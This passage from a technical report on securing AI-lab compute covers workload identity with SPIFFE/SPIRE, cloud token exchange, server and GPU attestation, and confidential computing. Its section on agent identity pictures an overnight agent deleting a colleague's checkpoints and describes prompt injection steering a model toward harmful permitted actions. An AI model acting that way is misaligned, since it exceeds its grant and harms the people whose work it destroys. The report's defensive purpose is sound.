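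The program doesn't need a secret because the kernel supplies the facts about it. An intruder who controls the kernel can falsify those facts to obtain every identity registered for that machine. But the server sends the machine only its own entries, so the intruder doesn't get the identities that programs use elsewhere.

On bare metal, SPIRE still needs an initial secret, in the form of a one-time code. The code is far less dangerous than a permanent key because it stops working once a SPIRE agent has used it. The agent also needs a copy of the server's public keys in advance, or it could connect to an impostor.

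A certificate from SPIRE establishes which program is making a request, but gives that program no permissions. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, points out that SPIFFE handles only authentication, so authorization needs something else, such as a policy engine. Engineers can easily overlook this, because a storage service that accepts any valid certificate from Larkfield's trust domain will appear to work, even though it lets unrelated programs, such as the one that books meeting rooms, read the weights.

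### Reading a checkpoint without a stored key

Suppose Larkfield is training a model called Atlas on its rented bare-metal cluster, and the job needs to load a checkpoint from an AWS storage bucket. To avoid leaving an AWS access key on the cluster, an administrator registers Larkfield's issuer in AWS beforehand, with the address where AWS can fetch the issuer's public keys. The administrator also creates a role that can read only the Atlas checkpoints, with a rule about who may assume it.

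The job starts at 10:00 and requests a token from the SPIRE agent on its machine, naming AWS as the audience. The SPIRE agent identifies the job and returns a signed token. The job sends this token to AWS's token service, along with the name of the role it is requesting.

| Field in the token | Value | What AWS checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | `id.larkfield.example` | an administrator has registered this issuer, and its public key verifies the signature |
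| Audience (`aud`) | `sts.amazonaws.com` | the token is meant for AWS's token service |
| Subject (`sub`) | `spiffe://larkfield.example/train/atlas/reader` | the role's rule allows this name |
| Issued at (`iat`) | 10:00 | the start of the token's life |
| Expires (`exp`) | 10:05 | this time has not passed |

If any check fails, AWS refuses the request. Otherwise it returns a temporary credential containing a key identifier, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. Larkfield has set the credential to expire after one hour. The job signs its storage request with the secret key and attaches the session token. The storage service checks the signature and the token, confirms that the role may read that file, and sends the checkpoint. At 10:30 the job gets a fresh token and repeats the exchange, while the old credential still has half an hour left in case something goes wrong.

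The cluster no longer holds a permanent AWS key that someone could copy into a home directory. If a thief found an old copy of the token or temporary credential in a backup six months later, it would have expired. A thief could still use a stolen token until 10:05, or a stolen temporary credential until 11:00. An hour may be enough to copy a checkpoint, so the job's machine still needs protection.

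The five-minute lifetime matches the sample SPIFFE token in Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft. In *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD*, Avirneni (2025) gives a sample token for the same exchange with AWS, but it lasts an hour, far longer than a program needs to make one request. The paper's sample isn't suitable for copying as it stands. AWS would reject the token because its issuer doesn't match the one in the role's rule, and the rule doesn't mention the audience.

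The job's token, like Maria's, should have only one audience. Where the platform offers another way to deliver tokens, Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho also rule out using environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Logging and debugging tools often record them and send them elsewhere. A file that only the job can read is safer, unless the program has a flaw that lets an outsider choose which files it opens.

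At least one AI lab accepts this kind of token from its customers. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* explains how a program on Azure can exchange its Microsoft token for a short-lived OpenAI one. A customer who does this has no permanent key to lose by leaving it on a server, as METR's researcher did.

### Subject rules that let in the wrong job

The subject rule is probably the easiest of AWS's checks to get wrong, because an asterisk in it can match any text. The role that reads Atlas checkpoints could have any of these rules:

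| Subject rule | Programs that can read the Atlas checkpoints |
|---|---|
| `spiffe://larkfield.example/train/atlas/reader` | the intended job |
| `spiffe://larkfield.example/train/atlas/*` | every Atlas program, including a plotting tool that an intern wrote |
| `spiffe://larkfield.example/train/*` | every training job at Larkfield |
| no subject rule | any program that can get a token for AWS from Larkfield's issuer |

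Suppose an engineer chooses `train/*` because Atlas has 40 jobs with different names and listing them all is tedious. Months later, a contractor runs a test job named `train/sandbox/test`. The job's token is genuine and unexpired, with the right issuer and audience. Its subject matches the rule, so AWS returns a credential and the contractor can copy the checkpoint. Every component has worked as designed, and the AWS log contains no error.

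Failing to check a token's subject is even more dangerous if several organisations share an issuer. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that the issuer field may not identify one trusted party on a platform with many customers. If a GPU cloud signs every customer's tokens under the same issuer name, a rule that checks only the issuer and audience could let in another customer's job. Larkfield should ask each provider whether its cluster has its own issuer.

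The same mistake can happen with systems that build and release software. Their tokens typically contain the name of the branch, or version, of the code that started the build. A lab may require reviews for changes to the main branch but let any engineer create other branches. An access rule that doesn't check the branch then gives unreviewed code the same access as reviewed code. Avirneni's example for GitHub avoids this by naming both the project and its main branch. But such rules break when a team reorganises its code, and an engineer in a hurry may well replace the specific names with an asterisk, which matches any name.

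OpenAI's instructions recommend matching a stable identifier for the program, and the administrator can also match the customer's Microsoft account. However, the default is risky because if the administrator leaves the permissions field blank, the resulting token can do everything the linked OpenAI service account can.

Careful naming makes narrow rules easier to write. Larkfield could put every program that may read the Atlas weights under `atlas/weights/` and let only two people register names there. A rule that allowed `atlas/weights/*` would then do little harm. But those two people could grant access to an AWS bucket without changing anything in AWS, so the lab should treat permission to register names in SPIRE as an administrator privilege.

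### One trust domain or several

Larkfield could run one trust domain for all five environments or a separate one for each. In a single domain, every program can check every other program's certificate without further setup. But losing the domain's signing key would be as dangerous as losing the one for SSH certificates, and would affect every program in every environment. Separate domains would confine the damage to one environment.

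Programs in different domains can still work together if the domains federate. Each domain publishes a trust bundle, which is the set of public keys that verify its certificates. Once machines in the leased hall have the bare-metal cluster's bundle, they can verify certificates from that cluster, though they still need rules about what its programs may do. When a domain changes its signing keys, it has to publish a new bundle, and any partner that misses the update will start to reject valid certificates. Federating every pair of domains takes 10 connections for five domains and 45 for 10. Most labs would need fewer, because many pairs of sites have no reason to communicate.

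The other way to connect domains is token exchange, as in the AWS example. The receiving domain's token service checks a foreign token and issues a local one. According to Segat, this gives the domain's owner full control over whom to accept, and the programs behind the token service don't need to change when the owner adds a new issuer. But the owner has to run the token service and register each foreign issuer by hand.

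A lab should be more careful about accepting a trust bundle from another company. If Larkfield accepts certificates from a neocloud's own SPIRE server, it depends on the neocloud to have identified each program correctly, because a SPIRE agent can check only programs on its own machine. Segat proposes adding evidence about the particular program, which the receiving domain could check remotely, and a shared ledger of public keys, which would let organisations federate without arranging it beforehand. The evidence would be useful to a lab, but the ledger seems unnecessary for one that can exchange keys when it signs a contract with each supplier.

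Larkfield could reasonably use one domain for the public cloud, the managed cluster and the bare-metal cluster, with the SPIRE server on a machine that the lab controls. The leased hall and the lab's own site, where the unreleased research model runs, should have a second domain. Test systems should have a third, so that a test certificate can't give access to anything in production. If a supplier insists on running the SPIRE server itself, that supplier's site should have its own domain.

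### SPIRE on a quarter of a million machines

Uber's *Our Journey Adopting SPIFFE/SPIRE*, which dates from 2024 or earlier, is one of the more detailed published accounts of using SPIRE at a large scale. Uber had 4,500 services running on more than 250,000 machines across Amazon's, Google's and Oracle's clouds and its own servers in leased data centres. Uber ruled out the cloud providers' own identity systems because its programs had to work together across all of these places.

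The size of the deployment caused problems that a small trial wouldn't reveal. Each SPIRE agent stored a certificate for every program that might run on its machine, potentially thousands. Uber changed the software to keep only recently used certificates, up to a fixed limit. This let Uber register about 2.5 times as many programs for a group of machines, and fewer signing requests cut processor use by 40%. Uber also spread the server's database reads across several copies of the database.

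To detect broken SPIRE agents, Uber runs a monitoring program on each machine that requests an identity every 10 seconds. Counting the failures produced false alarms whenever a machine was busy, so Uber switched to a score that rises with each failure and falls with each success. When the score gets too high, machines that hold no lasting data reboot automatically, while the others go to a repair process. Larkfield shouldn't copy the automatic reboots on its training cluster, where losing one machine can interrupt a job on thousands of accelerators.

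Uber also designed its identity system to depend on as few other services as possible. For example, the service that looks up machines' network addresses needs an identity to start. If the identity system also needed that service, neither could start after a power failure. A lab can find such circular dependencies by restarting a whole test cluster from a full shutdown.

Uber's account is good evidence that SPIRE can handle a large number of machines, but weaker evidence that it would suit a lab. Two of its writers also help run the SPIFFE and SPIRE projects, and it includes no figures for break-ins SPIRE prevented or outages it caused. Uber's machines all run the same operating system image, and its production programs run in containers. A lab that rents from several suppliers will rarely have such uniform machines.

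### Jobs that outlast their credentials

A six-week training run lasts far longer than any credential should. If each of 16,000 workers (the cooperating processes of one job) has a one-hour credential and renews it every 30 minutes, each makes 2,016 renewals and the whole job makes about 32 million. At a failure rate of one in a million, about 32 renewals would fail. These failures should be harmless, since a worker has another 30 minutes to retry. A server outage of more than half an hour is much worse, because credentials across the whole cluster start to expire.

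SPIRE replaces certificates before they expire and sends the new ones to running programs, but a training program that reads its credential only at startup will still fail when that credential expires. A credential in an environment variable always has this problem, because the platform can't change the variable after the program starts. A credential in a file works if the program rereads the file and the platform writes the new credential well before the old one expires, replacing the whole file in one step so that the program never reads half of it.

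A worker mostly needs its storage credential to load data or save a checkpoint. If the credential expires between saves, the worker can keep calculating while it retries, so Larkfield should write its training software to treat an expired credential as a delay rather than a fatal error. If the problem lasts until the next checkpoint, the job could save to encrypted disks on the cluster and alert someone.

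Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho advise against letting a token outlive its program, which is a risk if engineers issue one for the whole run. The sample Kubernetes token in their draft nevertheless lasts 365 days. Kubernetes can cancel a token when its program ends, but a service must check the token with Kubernetes to detect this. An outside service that checks only the signature and expiry time would accept the token until it expires.

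### Clusters that cannot reach the issuer

Some clusters have an unreliable connection to the lab's SPIRE server, or none at all. Certificates that the SPIRE agents already hold work until they expire, which covers a short break. For longer breaks, the cluster needs its own SPIRE server. SPIRE servers can form a hierarchy, in which a higher authority signs the local server's certificate, so local programs can renew their credentials without the outside link. This puts a signing key at the supplier's site, which is a good reason to give the site a separate trust domain, limiting what an attacker can do with a stolen key.

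To check a token, a cloud normally fetches the issuer's public keys over the internet, which it can't do if the issuer is on a private network. Larkfield could publish the keys on an ordinary web server, since they aren't secret, and keep the SPIRE server off the internet. OpenAI also lets administrators upload the keys, which would suit an issuer that publishes nothing. Someone then has to upload the new keys before every key change, or valid tokens will stop working.

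### Slurm jobs that share a Unix account

SPIRE's standard checks don't fit Slurm very well. For an ordinary Unix program, SPIFFE lists the user ID, group ID and file path as examples of what a SPIRE agent can check. Suppose the Atlas team runs every job as a Python script under one account, `atlas`. The job that reads checkpoints and a colleague's experiment then have the same user, group and path, because the path is that of the Python interpreter. The SPIRE agent can't distinguish them from these checks, so either job can get the identity used to read the weights.

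The easiest solution is to use more accounts. Isambard-AI's rule of one account per person per project would separate one project's jobs from another's. Larkfield could also run the checkpoint reader under an account that no person can log in to.

Containers allow a finer distinction. Uber identifies most of its programs by labels on their containers. The software that launches the containers applies the labels and has a SPIRE identity too, so a program can't simply choose its own label. A lab that runs containers under Slurm could do the same if users can't start containers with labels of their own.

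A lab could also write an extension for SPIRE, which accepts custom checks. Slurm can put each job's processes in a control group, which the kernel tracks, and the extension could read the job number from there. It should not rely on the job's environment variables, because the job can change them. The SPIRE agent would then need to know which identity each job may have. Uber built services it calls bridges for a similar purpose. Some of its schedulers notify a bridge when they start a program, and the bridge also checks regularly for any starts it missed. Building all this for Slurm would take substantial work, so most labs should probably try separate accounts first.

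### Sixteen thousand requests at launch

If 16,000 workers each renew a credential every 30 minutes, the server receives an average of about nine requests a second (16,000 ÷ 1,800). A modest server could probably manage that. At launch, however, all 16,000 workers request their first credential at nearly the same moment. If the server can sign 200 a second (an invented figure), the last worker waits 80 seconds. If workers give up after 10 seconds and try again, about 14,000 of them will send a second request while the server may still be processing their first, and the queue could grow.

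Workers that start together also renew together, so the burst would recur every half hour. Adding a random delay to each renewal prevents this with little overhead. Spread over 10 minutes, 16,000 renewals average about 27 a second.

The lab can also reduce the number of requests by having workers on the same machine share an identity. This is often possible because they belong to the same job and need the same files. With eight workers per machine, one per accelerator, sharing cuts 16,000 requests to 2,000. It also reduces the number of exchanges with the cloud's token service, which would otherwise receive thousands at once and might start refusing them.

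SPIRE agents can also fetch certificates before the job starts. Slurm, or a bridge attached to it, would register the job, wait until the agents had the certificates, and then start the workers. Uber's change to SPIRE could interfere with this, because an agent that keeps only recently used certificates may not have one for a new job. Uber gives no figures for this kind of launch, so Larkfield should measure one before relying on the system for an expensive run.

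### Standards for workload identity

SPIFFE came from an open-source project. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is now writing formal standards in the same area. Its most useful addition for a lab is probably a token tied to a private key. Like Maria's SSH certificate, the token is useless to a thief who doesn't have the key.

Three of the WIMSE group's documents were well advanced but still drafts in early September 2026. The draft that defines WIMSE's credentials was in its last round of comments within the group, and its editors hoped to finish before the November meeting in San Francisco, according to the IETF's notes of its July meeting. The IETF's *WIMSE Welcome and Chair Updates* shows that the draft on current practices had reached a later stage, and Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho revised it in August. By early September the group was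 also holding final discussions on a draft about signed web requests, according to the IETF's mailing list.

WIMSE doesn't yet cover exchanging tokens with clouds. One of the group's chairs told the July meeting that the three existing implementations were "not homogeneous" and that the group should look into them. For now, Larkfield has to write and test its subject rules separately for each cloud.

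A lab has little reason to wait for the finished standards. SPIFFE names already fit WIMSE's naming scheme, and the SPIFFE project has adopted the new type of token. A lab that starts with SPIRE now will probably have to update some software later, but it shouldn't have to rename its programs.

### Why an AI agent needs its own identity

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly sends a model information about a task and carries out the actions the model chooses. Suppose Maria starts an agent to tune a training job overnight and lets it use her certificate, and it deletes a colleague's checkpoints. The logs record the deletion under Maria's name. The administrators can't block the agent without blocking her and every other agent she has started. The agent can also open everything Maria can, although it needs only one job's settings.

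*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating an agent as a workload. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE name, and receives short-lived credentials while running. If the agent acts for a person, that person delegates authority to it. The services it contacts then use both the agent's and the person's identities to decide whether to allow a request, and they log both.

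Maria's overnight agent might have the name `spiffe://larkfield.example/agent/tuner/7731`. To use the cluster, it would exchange proof of that name, together with Maria's authorization, for a token that names Maria as the person and agent 7731 as the actor. The log would then show "agent 7731 for Maria", and an administrator could block the agent without interrupting Maria's work. An individual IETF draft from May 2026 defines one such exchange, in which the running copy of a program presents its own identity as the actor.

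Kasselman and colleagues also say that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials. If the model outputs a request to read a file, for example, the surrounding program attaches the credential, makes the request and gives the model only the result. This defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. A malicious web page can't make the model reveal keys it doesn't have. The page could still cause the model to request a harmful action that the agent is permitted to take, so the agent's permissions need limits as well.

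These proposals mostly combine existing standards. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an essay on how the draft by Kasselman and colleagues came about, argues that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. The draft's contributors work for OpenAI, Amazon and several companies that sell identity or security products, so they have a commercial interest in reusing what they already sell. Still, the argument is persuasive for a single agent, which gets a certificate in much the same way as any other program. By September 2026 the WIMSE group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

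In the IETF's July notes, one participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage because it confused separate definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload, citing one that has only a name and a stored secret. The second objection matters to a lab that buys an AI agent that runs on the vendor's servers. Larkfield's SPIRE agents can't inspect a program there, so the lab would have to either accept the vendor's tokens, with the same caution as for any outside issuer, or give the AI agent a narrow, short-lived credential.

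Agents that start other agents are a harder problem. A main agent might divide a task among 20 helpers that all use its credential, so the services they contact can't distinguish between them. If one helper goes wrong, the log doesn't show which, and blocking it means blocking them all. At the July meeting, one participant proposed a signed record of each step by which one agent passes authority to the next. Others replied that keys tied to a single program should already prevent helpers from sharing a credential, and that existing standards have ways to stop such sharing. Both sides may be right, since preventing sharing only works if each helper can quickly get its own credential.

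Larkfield can start by registering a separate identity for each kind of agent, with a new number for each run and each helper. It should also run agents on separate machines, or at least under separate Unix accounts. An agent that runs under Maria's account on her laptop can generally read her files and use her open connections, so it could still act as Maria even if it has its own identity.

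## Accepting machines the lab does not control

A lab can trust a job's identity only as much as it trusts the machine running the job. Somebody may have altered a rented server's firmware before the lab received it, so the lab has to check each rented server before sending it credentials or weights, and clean it before giving it back. Suppose Larkfield rents 250 bare-metal servers with eight Nvidia GPUs each, and another customer used them last month.

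### Terms to settle before signing

A lab has most influence over a supplier before it signs. Once a six-week job is running on the servers, the supplier has little reason to accept new duties. Thiergart and colleagues build on a US government rule that a purchase contract should state the security requirements, who is responsible for them and what the equipment must pass before the buyer accepts it. For Larkfield's servers, the terms might look like this:

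| Subject | Term to ask for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | named technicians only, with notice before each visit | compare door records with repair tickets |
| Management controllers | Larkfield holds the administrator passwords; the supplier gets read-only or temporary access | list every controller's accounts each week |
| Subcontractors | the same duties for the landlord and repair firms | read the clauses they signed |
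| Incidents | notice within 24 hours, even if the intruder reached only another customer | run a yearly exercise |
| Audits | the right to visit the site and to test isolation with Larkfield's own tools | do the first test before acceptance |
| Updates | a deadline for fixing serious flaws, and notice before firmware changes | compare versions with the makers' bulletins |
| Broken parts | failed disks stay on site until someone destroys them in front of a witness | match serial numbers |
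| Return | time for Larkfield to erase the servers itself, and written confirmation of what the supplier erases | inspect a sample before handover |

The subcontractor term is easy to forget. In Anthropic's Texas deal, a promise from Lambda about door access would mean little if Hut 8, which owns the building, had not made the same promise to Lambda. Thiergart and colleagues want security requirements to pass down to subcontractors and the buyer to look into its suppliers' suppliers.

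The lab should hear about other customers' incidents because those customers may share a network with it. Suppliers don't always welcome such openness. Nanos and colleagues recount that after SemiAnalysis published a finding about one GPU cloud's network, the provider's marketing team asked it twice to remove or soften the sentence. The provider had fixed the fault by then, and SemiAnalysis kept the sentence.

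A small lab may not get all these terms. Nanos and colleagues report that AI companies' security chiefs now take part in contract negotiations, which should help, but a supplier with a waiting list can still refuse. In that case, Larkfield could rent the servers but keep its unreleased models off them.

### What certificates and ratings leave out

Suppliers often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion of a company's security controls, on one date or over several months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing security risks, with policies, responsible people and regular reviews. The company chooses which services the audit covers. Neither standard requires the auditor to look for other customers' machines on the InfiniBand network or for software the last customer left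 in a network card.

A missing certificate is still a bad sign. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reports that some of the weakest providers in SemiAnalysis's first ratings had neither document.

Those ratings, called ClusterMAX, are the best-known independent comparison of GPU clouds. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* describes ten criteria and dates the second edition to November 2025. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists 85 providers from that edition. The firm directly recommends 37 of them: one in the platinum tier, five in gold, 12 in silver and 19 in bronze, the lowest tier it directly recommends.

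ClusterMAX rates performance and reliability as well as security, so its tiers aren't security ratings. Its first edition put Google Cloud in the bronze tier, below several neoclouds, but few security engineers would conclude that Google's cloud was less secure than all of them. Security can also vary within one provider. In tests for the third edition, Microsoft's Azure, a gold-tier provider, passed some checks for outdated software but was running an Nvidia driver older than the minimum safe version.

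Nanos and colleagues offer a free tool that compares a cluster's software with the latest safe versions. Larkfield should run it, but it covers only what a customer can see from inside the cluster. They know of only one neocloud, Together AI, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. This is a good practice, but it was Together AI's coding agent that leaked customers' prompts.

### From delivery to the first job

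Larkfield could take over the servers in this order:

1. Before delivery, the supplier sends each server's serial number and the public key of its security chip.
2. Larkfield connects the servers to a quarantine network, from which they can reach only its installation and enrolment services.
3. Its engineers change the management controllers' passwords, remove accounts they don't recognise and put the controllers behind a gateway.
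4. They reinstall the firmware of the servers, controllers, network cards and GPUs from copies signed by the makers.
5. They install Larkfield's own operating system and delete any login keys the supplier left.
6. Each server proves its identity and how it started, and the enrolment service registers it.
7. A tester working from several servers tries to reach other customers' machines, storage and management controllers.
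8. The servers run a harmless job for a few days before they receive any weights.

Step 5 matters because a single leftover key can give full control of every server in a cluster, as the provider's key did on one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested.

For each server, the lab needs a record of what it accepted. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a useful starting point. It has fields for the server model, the firmware of the management controller and GPUs, and the processor's security settings, with a column for the evidence behind each entry and who is responsible for it.

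Thiergart and colleagues would also have the lab test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests would check that the host can't read protected memory, that the chip produces valid proof of its identity and that it rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling works well for faults in a design or a shared setting, which affect every machine, but poorly for finding a few altered servers. If five of the 250 had altered firmware, a random sample of 20 would miss all five about 66% of the time.

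So every server needs the identity check, and the lab has to automate it. Checking 250 servers by hand at two hours each would take one engineer more than 12 weeks, but Larkfield wants to connect a new supplier within days.

### How a server proves its identity

Most modern servers have a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. Its maker gives it a unique private key that never leaves the chip, and normally a certificate for the matching public key. The chip also has registers that record how the server started.

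When the server powers on, its first firmware calculates a hash of the next program, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes. It sends the hash to the TPM and starts the program, which does the same for the one after it. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the TPM to combine a new measurement with the existing value:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

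The final value therefore depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. If somebody replaces the program that loads the operating system, the value changes, and later software can't restore the right one without restarting the server. This is called measured boot. Secure Boot, by contrast, refuses to run software without an approved signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes Secure Boot as a chain in which each stage checks the next, and advises users to begin verification with the hardware. A lab should use both, because Secure Boot will accept an old signed program with a known flaw, while the measurements show which version ran.

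To enrol a server, Larkfield's service first checks that the TPM's public key is on the supplier's list. It then sends the server a challenge that only that TPM can decrypt, to confirm that a second key, used for signing, is in the same chip. The TPM signs its register values together with a fresh random number, so an attacker can't replay an answer from before the server was altered. The service compares the values with the expected ones, and if they match, the server can receive its first SPIRE certificate.

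Larkfield gets the expected values by starting a reference server of each model with approved software. Three models, two firmware versions and two operating system images make 12 approved combinations. If the supplier updates the firmware without warning, all 250 servers may fail the check. An engineer under pressure may then approve the new values without finding out what changed, which defeats most of the check's purpose. The contract should therefore require notice of firmware changes.

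### The other computers inside a server

A TPM's measurements begin with firmware on the server's main processor. The management controller starts earlier and keeps running while the server is off. Unless the server has another chip that checks the controller, altered controller software may not affect the TPM's values. An attacker who controls the controller could wait until the server passes the TPM check, then restart the server or change its firmware. If an attacker alters the first firmware that the main processor runs, that firmware can also send the TPM false measurements.

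These controllers have had serious flaws. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It let an attacker bypass the login in AMI's MegaRAC, which several server makers build into their management controllers. That September, the server maker Supermicro issued fixes for two flaws that could let altered firmware pass its controllers' authenticity checks. A good password doesn't stop an attacker who can bypass the login, so the controllers need a separate network. And if a controller can accept altered firmware, a new customer can't rely on its report that an update succeeded.

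Some network cards also contain a complete computer. Nvidia's BlueField, for example, has its own processor, memory and operating system, and many GPU clouds use it to keep customers' networks apart. By default, the card trusts the server's administrator, but on rented bare metal that administrator is the customer the card is supposed to restrict. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this problem and found at least one server on which a customer could reach the card's internal computer. They also cite a 2025 advisory (CVE-2025-23299) for a memory-handling flaw in BlueField and ConnectX cards that may let a highly privileged user run their own code.

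Reinstalling a server's operating system doesn't change the software on its network card, so the previous customer could have left malicious code there. Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the card's software between customers and using a stricter mode that shuts out the server's administrator. Larkfield should ask for both. For its most valuable models, it should also insist on new servers, or on servers with an independent chip that checks the controller's firmware, because it can't be sure that a used machine has been completely cleaned.

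### How a GPU proves its identity

A server can pass the TPM check with a substituted or altered GPU inside. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have been able to prove their own identity since the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. Nvidia has published few details of how this works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

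Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. At start-up the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its reports. A program called a verifier then follows a chain of five certificates from the second key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one, and checks with Nvidia that none of the others has been revoked. Next it requests a signed report with 64 measurement records, compares them with the approved values Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver, and fails the GPU if any record doesn't match.

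The driver keeps a "ready" setting that tracks whether the system has passed the check. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, if someone switches this setting off afterwards, the driver won't load again until the virtual machine restarts.

The procedure establishes that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not that it is one of the 2,000 Larkfield rents or that it is in the right building. To catch a genuine GPU in the wrong place, Larkfield should keep a list of each GPU's identity certificate, recorded at acceptance, and reject any GPU whose certificate isn't on it.

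### What confidential computing protects

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or network, but a program has to decrypt the data before using it. Confidential computing protects data during use. The main processor creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the host system can't obtain, and the GPU extends this protection to its own work. Gu and colleagues note that the GPU's protection can't operate without the processor's. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the processor features it requires, TDX on Intel and SEV on AMD.

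Larkfield could use this even on bare metal, by running each job in a confidential virtual machine on its own server. An intruder who took over the host system through the management controller would find the job's memory encrypted. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that a virtual machine receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after it passes the checks.

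The protection depends on the generation of GPU:

| Where the data is | H100 | Blackwell (B200 and B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | encrypted | encrypted |
| Link between main processor and GPU | encrypted | encrypted |
| NVLink, which joins GPUs within a server | not encrypted | encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| The GPU's own memory | not encrypted | accounts differ |
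| Network between servers | software must encrypt | software must encrypt |

The H100 entries for NVLink and memory come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which also describes the Blackwell generation as encrypting GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe the weights in GPU memory as encrypted, but their detailed list of what the B200 encrypts omits GPU memory. Thiergart and colleagues treat data in accelerator memory as unencrypted during computation. A lab that cares whether GPU memory is encrypted should get a written answer from Nvidia.

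Somebody who controls the host can still learn some things about a job, and can switch it off, since confidential computing doesn't protect availability. In their H100 tests, Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left most of the surrounding details readable. An intruder could follow the state of the commands, estimate the size of some transfers from their timing, and perhaps make the GPU skip or repeat commands. The GPU blocked the host from nearly all of its control registers, but 1,042 locations still returned data whose purpose Nvidia hasn't published. The researchers didn't find exposed weights, although they couldn't inspect the closed-source software that moves them. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

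### The measured slowdown

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on one server with eight B200s, with and without confidential computing:

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Inference on one GPU, modified software | under 1% |
| Inference with a large model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | about 14% |
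| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Most of the slowdown on one GPU comes from the software around the model. Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, encryption adds about 12 microseconds, and some copying that normally happens in the background holds up the next step. In a simulation of a model producing text, sending about 180 pieces of work separately made each step 2.4 times slower. Combining them into one package cut the slowdown to 4%. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds a delay that software can't remove.

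Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. NVIDIA's results are similar, however. In its tests on eight B300s, confidential computing reduced inference throughput by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and prompt length. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test settings reached that level.

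For now, confidential computing suits inference much better than large-scale training. An 11% to 13% slowdown would add about five days to a six-week training run, which a lab might accept for its most valuable model, but that figure is for a single server. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network card, so data for another server must go through the main processor, on an encrypted route that carries about 10 gigabytes a second. A common 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 gigabytes a second. They didn't measure training across servers, but a job that needs the card's full speed would probably slow down far more than 13%.

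This may improve. A newer standard called TDISP allows a protected virtual machine to exchange data directly with a GPU or network card, but the hardware and drivers weren't yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack in the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs. That would help with models that fit in one rack, though a training job on 16,000 accelerators would still need more than 200 racks.

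### Attacks by someone with physical access

Two academic results from October 2025 show the limits of trusting these proofs from machines in somebody else's building. A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium used a device that cost about $50 to defeat the memory encryption of Intel and AMD processors on servers with an older type of memory. Later that month, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, an attack that cost under $1,000 and worked on servers with current memory. They recovered keys that the processors use to sign their proofs, and showed they could also undermine the proofs from Nvidia's confidential GPUs.

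Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop such physical attacks, and AMD said it didn't plan a fix. Nvidia's published threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. The companies had never promised this protection, but a buyer who reads that a data centre's operator can't see the data may not realise that this doesn't cover attacks by a technician with a modest budget and time alone with the server.

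Attestation therefore can't replace control of the building. It works well against network intruders and against a supplier's administrator who never touches the hardware. Larkfield also needs protection against the supplier's technicians, which means identifying visitors by name, installing cameras, locking racks and putting any opened server through acceptance again.

### TPUs and Trainium

Customers can verify less about Google's and Amazon's chips than about Nvidia's. In September 2025 *Confidential LLM Inference* described Nvidia's system as the only one for accelerators that was arriving on a large scale. On supported AWS machine types, customers can get signed measurements of the software that started in their virtual machine, but these don't include a certificate from the Trainium chip. In November 2025 Google described protected TPU environments for Private AI Compute, a service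 that processes requests from Google's own products. Customers who rent TPUs don't appear to get equivalent evidence.

This may matter less in a hyperscaler's own data centre, where the same company designs the chip, runs the building and employs most of the staff, so the customer has to trust it anyway. TPUs in a leased hall are different because a separate firm runs the site. A lab that leases billions of dollars' worth of TPUs is in a good position to ask for a way to verify each chip.

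### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host to confirm their identities. For example, two GPUs in different servers may need to combine their training updates. If the host gives each GPU the other's key, an intruder on the host could substitute the key of a machine the intruder controls, and the GPU would send its data there. Under the draft, each accelerator would check the other's identity with keys built into the hardware and encrypt everything that passes between them. It would also control which parts of its memory the host may read.

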